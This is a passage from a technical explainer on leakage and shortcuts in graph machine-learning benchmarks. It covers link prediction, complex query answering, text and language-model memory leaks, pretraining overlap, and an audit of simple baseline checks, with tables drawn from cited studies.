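| Test links | Network | Training links visible | SpotTarget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all | SAGE | 0.044 | 0.659 |
| Amazon, all | GATv2 | 0.060 | 0.694 |
| Amazon, all | MB-GCN | 0.171 | 0.697 |
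| Citations, all | SAGE | 0.821 | 0.822 |
| Citations, where the less connected paper has one link | SAGE | 0.275 | 0.515 |

An average can hide the problem. In the citation results, SAGE's overall score seems unaffected, but its score nearly doubles on links that involve a paper with only one link.

The Amazon results strongly support hiding target links, but not choosing them by degree. Nearly every link in that graph touches a node with fewer than five links, so SpotTarget hid almost all of them. Its selective rule matters only on the denser graphs, where the benefit is small. For citation links involving a one-link paper, hiding every target link already gave 0.486. On a co-authorship network, two of the four models did worse with SpotTarget than with no hiding, though one only slightly.

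Leaving the test links visible has a much larger effect. On the co-authorship network, it raised Hits@50, which measures how often a true link ranks in the top 50, from 57.6% to 83.8% for SAGE and from 55.2% to 99.9% for SEAL. This put SEAL ahead of SAGE. SEAL classifies the part of the graph around the two nodes, so it can easily detect a target link left there.

This mistake is easy to make with standard software. Zhu and colleagues report that the official examples for DGL, a popular library, left training target links visible for the library's first four years, and that PyTorch Geometric had no option to hide them in batches. As the previous section explained, any reversed copy of the target link must be hidden too.

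### Multi-step questions that need only one step

Some benchmarks use complex query answering, a task in which questions combine several links. For example, finding which actors appeared in a film that was shot in New York City and released on Blu-ray takes three links, from the film to the city, the disc format and the actor. The task is meant to test whether a model can reason over several missing facts.

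The standard benchmarks leave out answers that a model could find entirely from training links, but they keep an answer if even one link is missing. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, checked how many links were missing for each test answer. In their example from FB15k-237, the training data already show that *Spider-Man 2* was shot in New York and came out on Blu-ray, so a model can name Kirsten Dunst by predicting only that she was in the film, whereas naming Andy Serkis through *King Kong* requires predicting all three links.

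The table shows the share of test answers with only one link missing and the share with all links missing. NELL995 is a benchmark of facts that a program gathered from the web.

| Question | FB15k-237: one missing | FB15k-237: all missing | NELL995: one missing | NELL995: all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of two links | 98.1% | 1.9% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Chain of three links | 97.2% | 0.1% | 95.6% | 0.1% |
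| Two conditions | 96.0% | 4.0% | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| Three conditions | 91.6% | 0.2% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Two conditions, then a link (the film question) | 96.7% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Chain of two links, plus a condition | 86.8% | 0.2% | 49.5% | 0.9% |

The random split makes this almost inevitable. The test set holds about 6.6% of the links in FB15k-237. If each link in a three-link question is missing with probability $q = 0.066$, independently of the others, then among questions with at least one missing link the share with exactly one is

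$$\frac{3q(1-q)^2}{1-(1-q)^3} \approx 93\%$$

and the share with all three missing is about 0.16%. The measured shares for three-link questions are close to this. To get many questions with several missing links, a designer has to hide far more of the graph or select the questions deliberately.

The training links in these questions are not strictly leakage, because someone querying a real, incomplete knowledge graph would have them and should use them. But treating the average score as a measure of multi-step reasoning is misleading when, for most question types, more than nine in ten answers need only one prediction. Gregucci and colleagues report that the leading models do much worse on questions where every link is missing, and *Counting Still Counts* (2025), a later study of the same task, cites this finding.

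They built replacements for both benchmarks with equal numbers of answers at each level of difficulty, so an average no longer reflects mainly the easiest ones. The replacements keep the original random splits. For a third benchmark, based on a graph of dated events, they put the earlier links in training and the later ones in the test, which is closer to how a real graph grows.

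## Answers in node text and in a language model's memory

Deleting a university from a graph does not delete its name from the text attached to other nodes. Even if a designer removes the name from the text too, a language model may have memorized where a well-known person studied. Researchers check for these problems by masking text, leaving out the graph or replacing names. In one masking test, a language model's average precision fell from 0.820 to 0.738, while the scores of graph neural networks hardly changed. In question answering, deleting the links nearest the answer lowered every system's score by 10 to 21 points.

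### Cleaning the text as well as the graph

If Ana's node in the small graph has the description "Ana studied at Yale before joining Elm Hospital" and the rowing club's has "a student club at Yale University", deleting the Yale node changes neither description. WIKIALUMNI's averaged word vectors dilute a single mention of Yale, but a language model takes the full text as input, so one mention is enough to reveal the answer.

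To remove the name, a designer needs a list of every term that might refer to the university, including abbreviations and team nicknames. The designer has to clean every node, because message passing carries the club's text to Ana. If each university gets its own placeholder, such as "University 4" for "Yale", the placeholder identifies the class as well as the name did. Using the same placeholder for all universities avoids this.

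*HeTGB* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes some of the text that reveals the label in two of its five datasets. In Actor, the nodes are 4,416 actors, and each actor's text lists Wikipedia categories such as "American film actors". The labels come from those same categories, so *HeTGB* deletes the matching terms. In Amazon, the label is a product's average rating, grouped into five classes. *HeTGB* deletes the average but keeps up to five of the earliest individual ratings. The other three datasets contain university web pages that people sorted into student, faculty, staff, course and project pages. *HeTGB* leaves the text of these pages unchanged and reports how often the class names appear in it.

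| Share of pages with | Cornell | Texas | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No class name | 24.6% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| At least one wrong class name | 47.2% | 30.5% | 32.1% |
| Several class names | 30.3% | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Only the right class name (calculated from the first two rows) | 28.2% | 29.4% | 32.4% |

When exactly one class name appears on a page, it is the correct label 63% of the time at Cornell, 69% at Texas and 71% at Wisconsin. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that these words do not determine the label, but a model can still gain a lot from a clue that is right about two-thirds of the time. Using this clue is legitimate, however, because anyone sorting web pages would have their text.

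A search of the cleaned text in Actor for indirect cues to nationality and type of acting found none for 83.4% of the actors, cues to the right class for 13.9% and cues to a wrong class for 2.7%. Yet a fine-tuned language model given only the text classified 76.3% of actors correctly. The cues found are too rare to explain most of that accuracy. Either one class is so common that guessing it scores well, or the text contains clues that the search missed.

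For Amazon, they calculated that the early ratings remove an average of 21.3% of the uncertainty about the final class, where 100% would mean that the ratings determine the class. If a product has five ratings or fewer, the early ratings are all of its ratings, so the label can be calculated from them. The language model scored 63.0% on Amazon from text alone, while no method that also used the links got above 53%. One possible reason is that the language model can read the ratings as numbers, whereas most of the other methods first compress each text into a vector. Retraining the language model without the ratings would test this. Early ratings are fair evidence for forecasting a product's rating from its first reviews, but not for predicting it from the product and its links.

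### Masking text in four steps

*ArtifactLinker* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of removing more and more of the text. Its graph has 14,053 nodes from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models and datasets, along with related papers and code. One task is to predict which models have a published test result on which datasets. A model's documentation often names those datasets, so the text can state the link to be predicted.

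A language model summarised the documentation, and the summaries were then masked at four levels. Each level includes the masking at the levels above it in the table. Average precision measures how well a method ranks true links above false ones, and a perfect score is 1. Of the five graph neural networks in this test, NCN is the best and GATv2 is the worst.

| Level | What it masks | NCN | GATv2 | Language model |
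|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Test scores | 0.283 | 0.149 | not given |
| L1 | Dataset names | 0.292 | 0.142 | 0.820 |
| L2 | Types of task | 0.304 | 0.149 | not given |
| L3 | Other identifying names, and claims such as "state of the art" | 0.300 | 0.146 | 0.738 |

The correlation between the language model's yes-or-no predictions and the truth also fell, from 0.615 at L1 to 0.419 at L3. So the text still helped the language model after the dataset names were removed, and the graph networks evidently did not depend on the masked words.

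Some of the language model's loss may not come from removing shortcuts. L2 hides the type of task, which is fair evidence because researchers usually test translation models on translation datasets. The comparison starts after the dataset names, the most obvious giveaway, have been removed, so their effect is unknown.

Masking leaves the links unchanged, so the graph networks could still be using shortcuts in them even though their scores are stable. If a model and a dataset both link to the same paper, that paper may well report the test result. NCN could use this shortcut because it scores a pair partly by the neighbours the two nodes share. Deleting the paper nodes and retraining would show how much NCN relies on them.

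The language model may have scored higher than the graph networks only because it was tested on a smaller and easier set of pairs. The graph networks ranked about 5.3 million pairs, of which roughly 0.1% were true links, and running a language model on that many would be expensive.

### Questions that no single node should answer

A designer can also choose questions whose answers are not written in any one node. *GraphInfer-Bench* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires that neither a single node's content nor a path through the graph determines the answer, and that a model read links and text together. Its 42,000 questions come from six graphs of papers, patents, products, encyclopedia articles and physics questions. Models see node titles but not abstracts or subject labels.

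The table gives the main results, averaged over the six graphs. The first four rows show the percentage correct. The last row shows how well the model's grouping matches the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Best graph neural network | Claude Opus 4.7, no extra training | Best language model fine-tuned on the graph as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the subject of a node whose title is hidden | 61.3 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
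| Say whether two nodes are linked | 84.9 | 99.2 | 82.1 |
| Name the theme of a group of nodes | 89.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Find the node that does not belong | 41.2 | 64.2 | 39.0 |
| Split the nodes into communities | 0.457 | 0.311 | 0.276 |

According to the abstract, graph neural networks match or beat the best language model on all five tasks, but Claude is well ahead on two of them.

The hidden-title task clearly meets the requirement because the model has to work from the neighbours, but the link task may not. The prompt lists the nodes and then the links between them. Peng and colleagues specify what they leave out of every prompt, such as subject labels and the hidden title, but the link the model is asked about is not among these items. If that link stays in the list, the model only has to look it up, which would explain Claude's 99.2%.

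In the theme task, all the nodes in a group share one label, so a single title may be enough to answer correctly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to classify papers in an arXiv citation graph that GraphInfer-Bench also uses. The model saw only each paper's own text and got 73.8% right. Llama-3-8B, which had the best average of the text-tuned models in GraphInfer-Bench's main results, got 71.3% on the theme task for that graph with a whole group to read. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training data, but it gives little reason to think that the task requires several nodes.

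For the outlier task, the designers pick a node whose title is unlike the others in its group, so a program that ignores the links and chooses the most unusual title might do well. The main results don't include a model given only one title, or all the titles without links, so it is unclear how many questions require the graph.

Only the last of the benchmark's four layers of quality control deals with leakage. The first three (scripted rules, two language-model judges and a human check) check the reference answers and explanations for errors. Before the data is split, the fourth layer removes repeated questions, such as two that hide the title of the same node. For the theme task, it also removes one of any two groups whose shared nodes make up at least half of all the nodes in either. This removed 2,492 questions.

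The fourth layer compares questions only within a task, although all five tasks draw on the same pool of neighbourhoods. A training question could therefore reveal the theme of a neighbourhood whose central title is hidden in a test question, which could help models trained on all the tasks together. Assigning each neighbourhood to training or test before writing any questions would prevent this.

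### What a language model already knows

A language model may have been trained on thousands of biographies, so it can often answer where a famous person studied without a graph. The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the graph. If a model gets 50% right without it and 70% with it, the graph accounts for a net gain of 20 points. The other 50 points are ambiguous, because when the model has the graph, those answers could come from the graph or from the model's memory.

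*ArtifactLinker* makes this kind of comparison on the task of predicting how well a model will score on a dataset. The table shows how often each language model picked the best-scoring candidate and how closely its ranking of the candidates matched the true ranking (Kendall's tau).

| Language model | Best pick, no graph | Best pick, with graph | Tau, no graph | Tau, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
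| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 59.1% | 0.367 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 0.174 | 0.207 |

Predicting the same score for every candidate picks the best one 2.9% of the time, so most of these models' performance does not require the graph. But the runs without the graph still included text descriptions, so they do not show whether a model recalled an answer or read it in the text. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a stricter baseline for question answering, in which the language model retrieves nothing.

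Another check is to replace the names. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on graphs written out as text, gives every entity an invented name. In its graph of historical countries, the new names still sound like countries. In the small graph, Ana might become "Mira" and Yale "Norwick University". The links are unchanged, so a model can still reason from them, but it cannot use memorized facts about Mira. Any drop in score roughly measures how much the real names helped.

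Renaming is only a rough test because names also carry legitimate evidence, as when a hospital's name mentions its city. The designer must also rename everything consistently, since a rowing club that keeps its name can still reveal Yale. Even after renaming, a model might recognise a famous person from an unusual combination of jobs, dates and places.

*Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025) measured the effect of anonymising names in conversations based on a small knowledge graph. Anonymising raised a score for how closely the model kept to the supplied facts in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 5.3 points out of 100. One measure of general quality fell by 2.2 to 3.5 points in three of the four. Real names therefore seem to draw models away from the graph, at least a little. The experiment scored use of the graph rather than correct answers,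 so it does not show how much memory inflates benchmark accuracy.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces names with placeholders in the pretraining text, so the model cannot learn to associate facts with a person's name. At test time, the same procedure hides the names in the question and any supporting text, then restores them in the answer. The method requires training a model from scratch, so it cannot show how much an existing model has memorized.

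A benchmark designer can also ask about events that happened after the model's training data ends. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) uses the IKGWQ benchmark, whose questions concern new facts that older knowledge graphs lack. This prevents answering from memory only temporarily, because later models will be trained on text that includes those facts.

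### Test graphs in the pretraining data

Models pretrained on graphs can have the same problem. ULTRA learns from three knowledge graphs and predicts links in others without further training. *SEMMA* (Arun, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared ULTRA's pretraining data with the 54 datasets used to evaluate it and found that in 30 of them, the test graph shares at least one triple with the pretraining data. This happens because many of the datasets come from the same few sources, such as Freebase, WordNet and Wikidata.

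They distinguish indirect leakage, where the shared triple is part of the graph that the model receives as input at test time, from direct leakage, where the shared triple is the link the model has to predict. The 30 datasets are those with indirect leakage of at least one triple.

They then dropped every dataset with either kind of leakage, which left 22. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for ULTRA and for their own model, SEMMA, which adds information from relation names.

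| Datasets | ULTRA | SEMMA |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 0.365 | 0.374 |
| The 22 without overlap | 0.347 | 0.353 |

Arun and colleagues point out that SEMMA stays ahead, but its lead of 0.006 on the 22 datasets is no larger than the standard deviation over five runs, so it could easily be chance.

The fall in ULTRA's score also does not measure the effect of leakage, because the 22 datasets may be harder. Among the datasets where both the nodes and the relations can be new to the model, ULTRA's average is higher without overlap, at 0.388 on the eight clean datasets against about 0.32 on the other 15 (calculated from the published averages).

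ULTRA is also less able to memorise facts than a large language model. It learns general patterns in how relations connect and stores no vector for any particular person, university or relation. SEMMA, which extends it, has only 227,000 parameters. A proper test would remove the shared triples, repeat the pretraining and evaluate on the same datasets. SEMMA's pretraining took about nine hours on one graphics processor, so this would take little computing time.

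### Deleting the triple that supports the answer

In knowledge-graph question answering, a system receives a question and a graph that normally contains the facts needed to answer it. Deleting those facts shows how much the system depends on them. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of deletion on 1,050 questions, each with its own small graph. They deleted 30% of the links each time, or fewer if too few of the right kind existed.

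If the question is "Where did Ana study?", the answer is Yale, and the graph has ten links, random deletion removes any three of them. Answer-adjacent deletion starts with the links that touch Yale, then removes links one step further away. Source-context deletion removes links that touch Ana but not Yale. The table shows the points lost after each deletion and the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

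| System | Full graph | Random | Source-context | Answer-adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, given the graph as text | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, given the graph as text | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 17.0 |
| GoG, an agent that explores the graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
| KG-GPT, a prompting method | 45.7 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| ReaRev, a trained graph model | 80.8 | 4.5 | −1.2 | 11.9 |
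| NSM, a trained graph model | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | 12.1 |

Deleting links next to the answer hurt all 13 systems the most. But NSM gained 24.1 points when links around the question's subject were deleted, presumably because it had fewer wrong answers to choose from. The trained models learned on complete graphs and were not retrained after the deletions, so part of their loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing facts.

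After answer-adjacent deletion, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 64.0. Some of that score may come from memory, but the deletion often leaves part of the evidence in place. On average, the four language models given the graph as text lost 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest, which offer more routes to the answer. Questions where the answer has lost all its links would be a better test of memory, because the answer's node disappears from the prompt and a correct reply is likely to come from memory. Wang, Dong and colleagues do not score those questions separately.

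Other studies delete triples along the known path from the subject of the question to the answer. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) removes 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of them. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) also deletes every other relation between the same two nodes, including any inverse links.

Here too, text can reveal a deleted fact. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* gives systems the full Wikipedia articles about the entities on the path, which may well state the missing fact. It then checks whether a retrieved passage supports each triple a system fills in. If a triple is correct but no passage supports it, the system probably remembered or guessed it.

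## Testing whether a shortcut remains

A designer can check a benchmark by running methods that should do badly on it. If a lookup through a single neighbour scores almost as well as the best trained model, the benchmark probably contains a shortcut. Simple methods have come close to the best models on most standard datasets for predicting links in new graphs. A benchmark that passes every check may still reveal the label, because each check finds only the clues that its method can use.

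### The audit in order

The eight tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Any counts should use the training labels, and any scores should use the validation nodes, so that the test set stays untouched.

| Test | Result that should worry a designer |
|---|---|
| 1. Always predict the commonest label | A score near that of the trained models |
| 2. Features without links | A score near the full model's, or high accuracy on a label that the features should not contain |
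| 3. Links without features | Near-perfect accuracy |
| 4. One-neighbour lookup | A score near the full model's, or a few neighbours that almost settle the label for many nodes |
| 5. Label propagation | A high score that collapses without one type of node |
| 6. A graph score with nothing to learn, such as PageRank or the number of links | A score near that of the trained models |
| 7. Full model with the suspect nodes restored | Little or no gain |
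| 8. Full model with each relation removed in turn | A large loss from a relation with few links |

If the graph has dates, the designer should add the label-window probe, with which Wang and colleagues found the day that each label describes.

### Guessing, features and links

In WIKIALUMNI, always predicting one university scores only 4.2%. The equivalent in link prediction is to rank possible answers by how often each occurs with the relation. Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues (2026) tried this on questions about people's professions in *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion*. In the full FB15k-237 graph, "actor" accounts for 20.7% of profession links, and the popularity ranking has an MRR of 0.432. In one of the smaller inductive datasets that researchers cut from that graph, "actor" accounts for 66.2% and the MRR is 0.848. This dataset includes only a few professions,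 and people whose profession was left out have no profession link. A model can therefore answer most of its profession questions without using any information about the person.

The feature-only test is of little use unless the designer tunes the model properly. Katsman, Lou and Gilbert tuned a plain neural network on seven popular datasets in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024). On one graph of Amazon products, it reached 82.6% accuracy, up from 44.9% in an earlier paper and equal to a standard graph neural network (GCN). The table shows four of the other datasets.

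| Dataset | Features only, earlier paper | Features only, tuned | GCN | Best graph network listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo | 69.6 | 88.0 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| Coauthor CS | 88.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 95.8 |
| PubMed | 74.2 | 86.8 | 78.8 | 91.4 |
| Cora | 61.6 | 69.4 | 81.3 | 90.2 |

Katsman and colleagues conclude that links add little on five of the seven datasets. That seems too strong for Amazon Photo, where the best graph network leads by 7.8 points. They also tuned only their own model and copied the graph networks' scores from earlier papers, which favours the features. A paper's words are fair evidence of its subject, so strong features are not leakage. But a dataset where links add little is a poor test of how well a model uses them.

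To test the links alone, the designer replaces every node's features with a one-hot vector or a constant. TransE gets 34.0% from WIKIALUMNI's links, which is no cause for alarm, but DeepWalk's 99.4% on DBLP papers, also without any text, should have raised suspicion of a shortcut.

### A one-neighbour lookup by hand

The lookup takes one of a person's neighbours and predicts the most common training label among the people who share that neighbour. Suppose a graph has 1,000 training people, 100 from each of ten universities, and the designer has already deleted the university nodes. The counts below are invented.

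| Relation and neighbour | Training people with this link | Commonest label | Share | Adjusted share | Right answers beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| memberOf Yale Bulldogs (sports teams) | 50 | Yale, 46 | 92% | 78% | 41.0 |
| worksFor Elm Hospital | 40 | Yale, 12 | 30% | 26% | 8.0 |
| memberOf Yale Rowing Club | 9 | Yale, 8 | 89% | 47% | 7.1 |
| nationality United States | 900 | Duke, 95 | 11% | 11% | 5.0 |
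| birthPlace a small village | 1 | Duke, 1 | 100% | 18% | 0.9 |

Ana has all of these links except the one to the Bulldogs. If the lookup simply followed the neighbour with the highest share, it would choose the village and predict Duke on the strength of one person. The adjusted share corrects for small counts. If $n$ training people have the link, $c$ of them have the commonest label and there are $K$ classes, it is

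$$\frac{c+1}{n+K}$$

This gives 2/11 (18%) for the village and 9/19 (47%) for the rowing club. The lookup now uses the club and correctly predicts Yale.

To find nodes that may reveal the label, the designer ranks every neighbour in the graph, not just Ana's, by the last column, $c - n/K$. This is the number of people whose label can be predicted correctly from the neighbour, minus the number expected from guessing, so it reflects both accuracy and coverage. The Bulldogs rank first by a wide margin. But the hospital, which is ordinary evidence, ranks just above the rowing club, so the designer should read this column together with the share. One reasonable rule is to inspect every neighbour with a share above 80% and at least five people, starting at the top of the ranking.

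The next step is to count how many people in the validation set have at least one such neighbour. If 300 out of 1,000 do and the lookup gets 270 of them right, those neighbours alone could account for 27 percentage points of a model's accuracy. On a benchmark like WIKIALUMNI, that would be most of the best model's 42.4% accuracy.

(As with label propagation, the lookup has to leave a training person out of the counts when it predicts that person's label.)

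Meilicke and colleagues built their baseline entirely from rules about as simple as this lookup. One rule is that a person who won a certain visual-effects award worked as a make-up artist, which is right 26.3% of the time. Other rules use the popularity ranking, the mere presence of a relation, or another link between the same two nodes. The baseline scores each answer by the most reliable rule that supports it. Its average MRR across 27 inductive datasets is 0.429, compared with 0.435 for ULTRA, the pretrained graph model from the previous section.

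The baseline takes its counts from the graph that every model receives, so this is a shortcut, not leakage. The near-tie means that a good score on these datasets is weak evidence of multi-step reasoning, but it doesn't prove that ULTRA relies on the same counts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a clue exists but doesn't show that other models use it.

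A one-neighbour lookup can't find an answer two steps away, such as the venues of an author's papers. The designer can extend the lookup to two steps or use label propagation, which carries labels further. A high score from label propagation often means only that linked nodes tend to share a label, as coauthors tend to share a field. On Coauthor Physics, for instance, it reaches 86.6%. Repeating the run without one type of node is more informative. If label propagation scored 95% on DBLP with the 20 venues and 60% without them (invented figures), the venues would clearly be revealing the label.

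### PageRank on new graphs

Personalized PageRank scores every node by how likely a random walker is to be there if the walker keeps jumping back to a starting node $s$. The score of node $v$ is

$$\alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^k \, P_k(s \to v)$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of jumping back at each step and $P_k(s \to v)$ is the probability that a walk of $k$ random steps from $s$ ends at $v$. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the factor $(1-\alpha)^k$ is 0.72 for two-step walks and 0.44 for five-step walks, so nodes with many short routes from $s$ score highest. The formula ignores relation types, which means it ranks the answers to "where did Ana study?" and "where does Ana work?" in the same order.

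In *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024) nevertheless found that it does well on datasets where the test graph consists of new nodes. The table gives Hits@10 in percent. The second and fourth rows are averages over four inductive datasets.

| Dataset | PageRank | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, original | 2.7 | 66.6 |
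| FB15k-237, inductive | 42.7 | 66.2 |
| WN18RR, original | 46.2 | 59.9 |
| WN18RR, inductive | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| ILPC-Large, inductive | 22.5 | 14.6 |

Shomer and colleagues report an average shortfall of 25–29% for PageRank on inductive datasets. As a share of the best model's score, the gap in their tables is smaller, at about 15% when only the nodes are new and 22% when some relations are also new.

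The cause is how researchers cut these datasets out of larger graphs. They pick a few starting nodes, collect everything within two steps (up to a limit) as the training graph, and delete its links from the original. They then cut the test graph from what is left. The deletion breaks many routes between nodes that were only loosely connected, so the wrong answers to a question are much further from its subject. Right answers stay about as close as before because they usually have several short routes to the subject. Across 25 datasets, the difference in distance between right and wrong answers has a correlation of 0.87 with PageRank's score.

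Changing the settings of this procedure did not help much. Shomer and colleagues tried 17 combinations on FB15k-237. PageRank's lowest average score was 16.6%, and that was only when the training graph was very small.

They therefore rebuilt the datasets by dividing each graph into clusters that have many links within them and few between them. One cluster becomes the training graph and others the test graphs. Separating the clusters cuts few links, so distances within each cluster hardly change. PageRank's average fell from 21.4% to 10.8% on the FB15k-237 datasets with new relations, and from 66.0% to 45.1% on WN18RR.

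PageRank still scores 66.2% on one of the two rebuilt WN18RR test graphs, higher than three of the five trained models. The original WN18RR already had the shortcut, so a faithful sample of it has the shortcut too.

### Counting links

Outside knowledge graphs, the usual link-prediction test requires a model to distinguish hidden real links from an equal number of sampled unconnected pairs. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, showed that a node's degree, the number of links it has, often reveals which pairs are linked. A node with 20 links is 20 times as likely as a node with one to appear in a randomly chosen real link, but the two are about equally likely to appear in a randomly chosen unconnected pair.

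The simplest way to exploit this is to multiply the degrees of the two nodes. Across 90 graphs, this product had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th of 26 methods. AUC is the probability that a method scores a real link above a false one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Aiyappa and colleagues also derive the AUC for graphs where the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their integral simplifies to

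$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all nodes have the same degree, $\sigma$ is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. It rises to 0.84 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.98 at $\sigma = 2$, without the method learning anything about which nodes belong together.

The designer can correct this by sampling the false pairs with the same bias. This means making a list in which a node with $k$ links appears $k$ times, drawing pairs from it, and discarding any that are already linked. The degree product's score then falls to 0.54, putting it in last place, while GCN rises from 14th to 2nd. The corrected ranking also better matches how well the methods recommend new links for each node, which is closer to how people use them.

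Degree is still fair evidence, since popular people do make more new friends, but a test that can nearly be solved with degree alone is a poor measure of anything else a model has learned. Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction*, found a related flaw in tests that rank the right answer against a small random sample of wrong ones. So few of the wrong answers are plausible that a simple rule-based method matches the best models on these tests.

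### Restoring nodes and removing relations

Restoring the suspect nodes and retraining the network shows what removing them achieved. If the network scores 42% on the cleaned graph and 99% with the universities back, the removal clearly took away information it was using. If the score hardly changes, the label may still be available by another route, or the network may be bad at using the restored nodes, as R-GCN seems to have been with DBLP's venues. Running the one-neighbour lookup on the restored graph helps to distinguish these cases. If the lookup scores 100% and the network doesn't, the network is failing to use the restored nodes fully.

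A designer who removes relations one at a time needs to allow for the number of links lost. In WIKIALUMNI, memberOf makes up about a tenth of all links, and dropping a random tenth lowered rGCN's score by 2.7 points. A similar drop after removing memberOf would be expected from the lost links alone, but a drop of 15 points would suggest that team memberships revealed many of the labels.

This test fails when two relations record the same fact, as alumniOf and hasAlumnus do. Removing only one of them hardly changes the score, so both look harmless. The designer should therefore also train on each relation alone. Each version of the test takes 145 training runs on WIKIALUMNI (29 relations with five runs each), so it makes sense to try the lookup on each relation first.

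### Perturbation profiles

Some researchers run a fixed set of alterations on many datasets and compare the results. Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, built software for this called GTaxoGym. It makes 13 altered versions of a dataset, six with changed features and seven with changed links. For example, it deletes all the links, rewires half of them at random, cuts the graph into small pieces or gives every node the same features. A dataset's sensitivity profile is the list of values

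$$\log_2 \frac{\text{AUC on the altered data}}{\text{AUC on the original data}}$$

A value of 0 means that the alteration made no difference, and a fall in AUC from 0.9 to 0.6 gives −0.58.

Liu and colleagues profiled 49 datasets. On all 25 that involve classifying nodes in a single fixed graph, a graph neural network did almost as well after any change they made to the links. On some of these datasets, removing the features also made little difference, which suggests that features and links carry much the same information. The choice of network hardly affected the profiles, which correlated above 0.9 across all six networks they tried.

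A profile is useful for spotting datasets that don't test the use of links, but it detects leaks poorly. GTaxoGym ignores the type and direction of links, so it can't distinguish alumniOf from worksFor. Its alterations also affect the whole graph, whereas a leak may involve only 24 nodes. To find leaks, a designer would have to add alterations for specific relations or nodes, which would be equivalent to running the last two tests of the audit.

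*No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a pass-or-fail test for datasets where each label belongs to a whole graph, such as a molecule. If a task needs both features and links, models should do significantly better on the original data than on any altered version. Only three of 13 popular datasets passed, and five met none of the requirements. On a dataset of enzymes, deleting every link improved the models' performance.

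### Looking at a model's explanations

Another approach is to train a model and see which nodes it relies on. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, do this with a method called XIGL. It measures how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in each node's features, and an expert marks the nodes that the model ought to ignore. Training then continues with an added penalty,

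$$\lambda \, \frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where $s_j$ is the model's sensitivity to node $j$, $e_j$ is 1 for relevant nodes and 0 for the others, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is the share of the model's squared sensitivity that falls on nodes it should ignore.

XIGL was tested on two datasets with planted shortcuts. In one, a small pattern of nodes determines which of two classes a random graph belongs to, but each training graph also contains a node whose colour reveals the class. In the other, the graphs represent handwritten digits with patches of colour, and in training the colour matches the digit. Neither clue predicts the label in the test data. The table shows test accuracy when every training graph has expert marks.

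| Network | Random graphs, no marks | Random graphs, marks | Digits, no marks | Digits, marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 | 71.2 | 26.3 | 30.6 |
| GIN | 52.9 | 74.2 | 0.2 | 33.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 | 70.5 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| GAT | 50.9 | 74.3 | 22.6 | 25.3 |

The marks helped in seven of the eight comparisons. But on the random graphs, the scores with marks had standard deviations of 18 to 21 points over five runs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Younesian and colleagues also tried to save experts' time by having them mark fewer than a fifth of the graphs. No single rule for choosing those graphs was always best, and choosing at random worked best for GIN on both datasets.

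These experiments provide little evidence about whether an expert would notice an unknown shortcut. The marks came from the datasets' known design, not from people, and the giveaway colour in the random graphs had a feature value of 100, while ordinary colours had a value of 1.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested that question more directly with three types of explanation. None reliably revealed a shortcut that the user did not already know about, and inconspicuous shortcuts, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to detect. Methods that score parts of the input, as XIGL does, also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model was not using. Explanations are therefore more useful for investigating a shortcut suspected from the lookup than for finding one.

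### Why a passed audit is not proof

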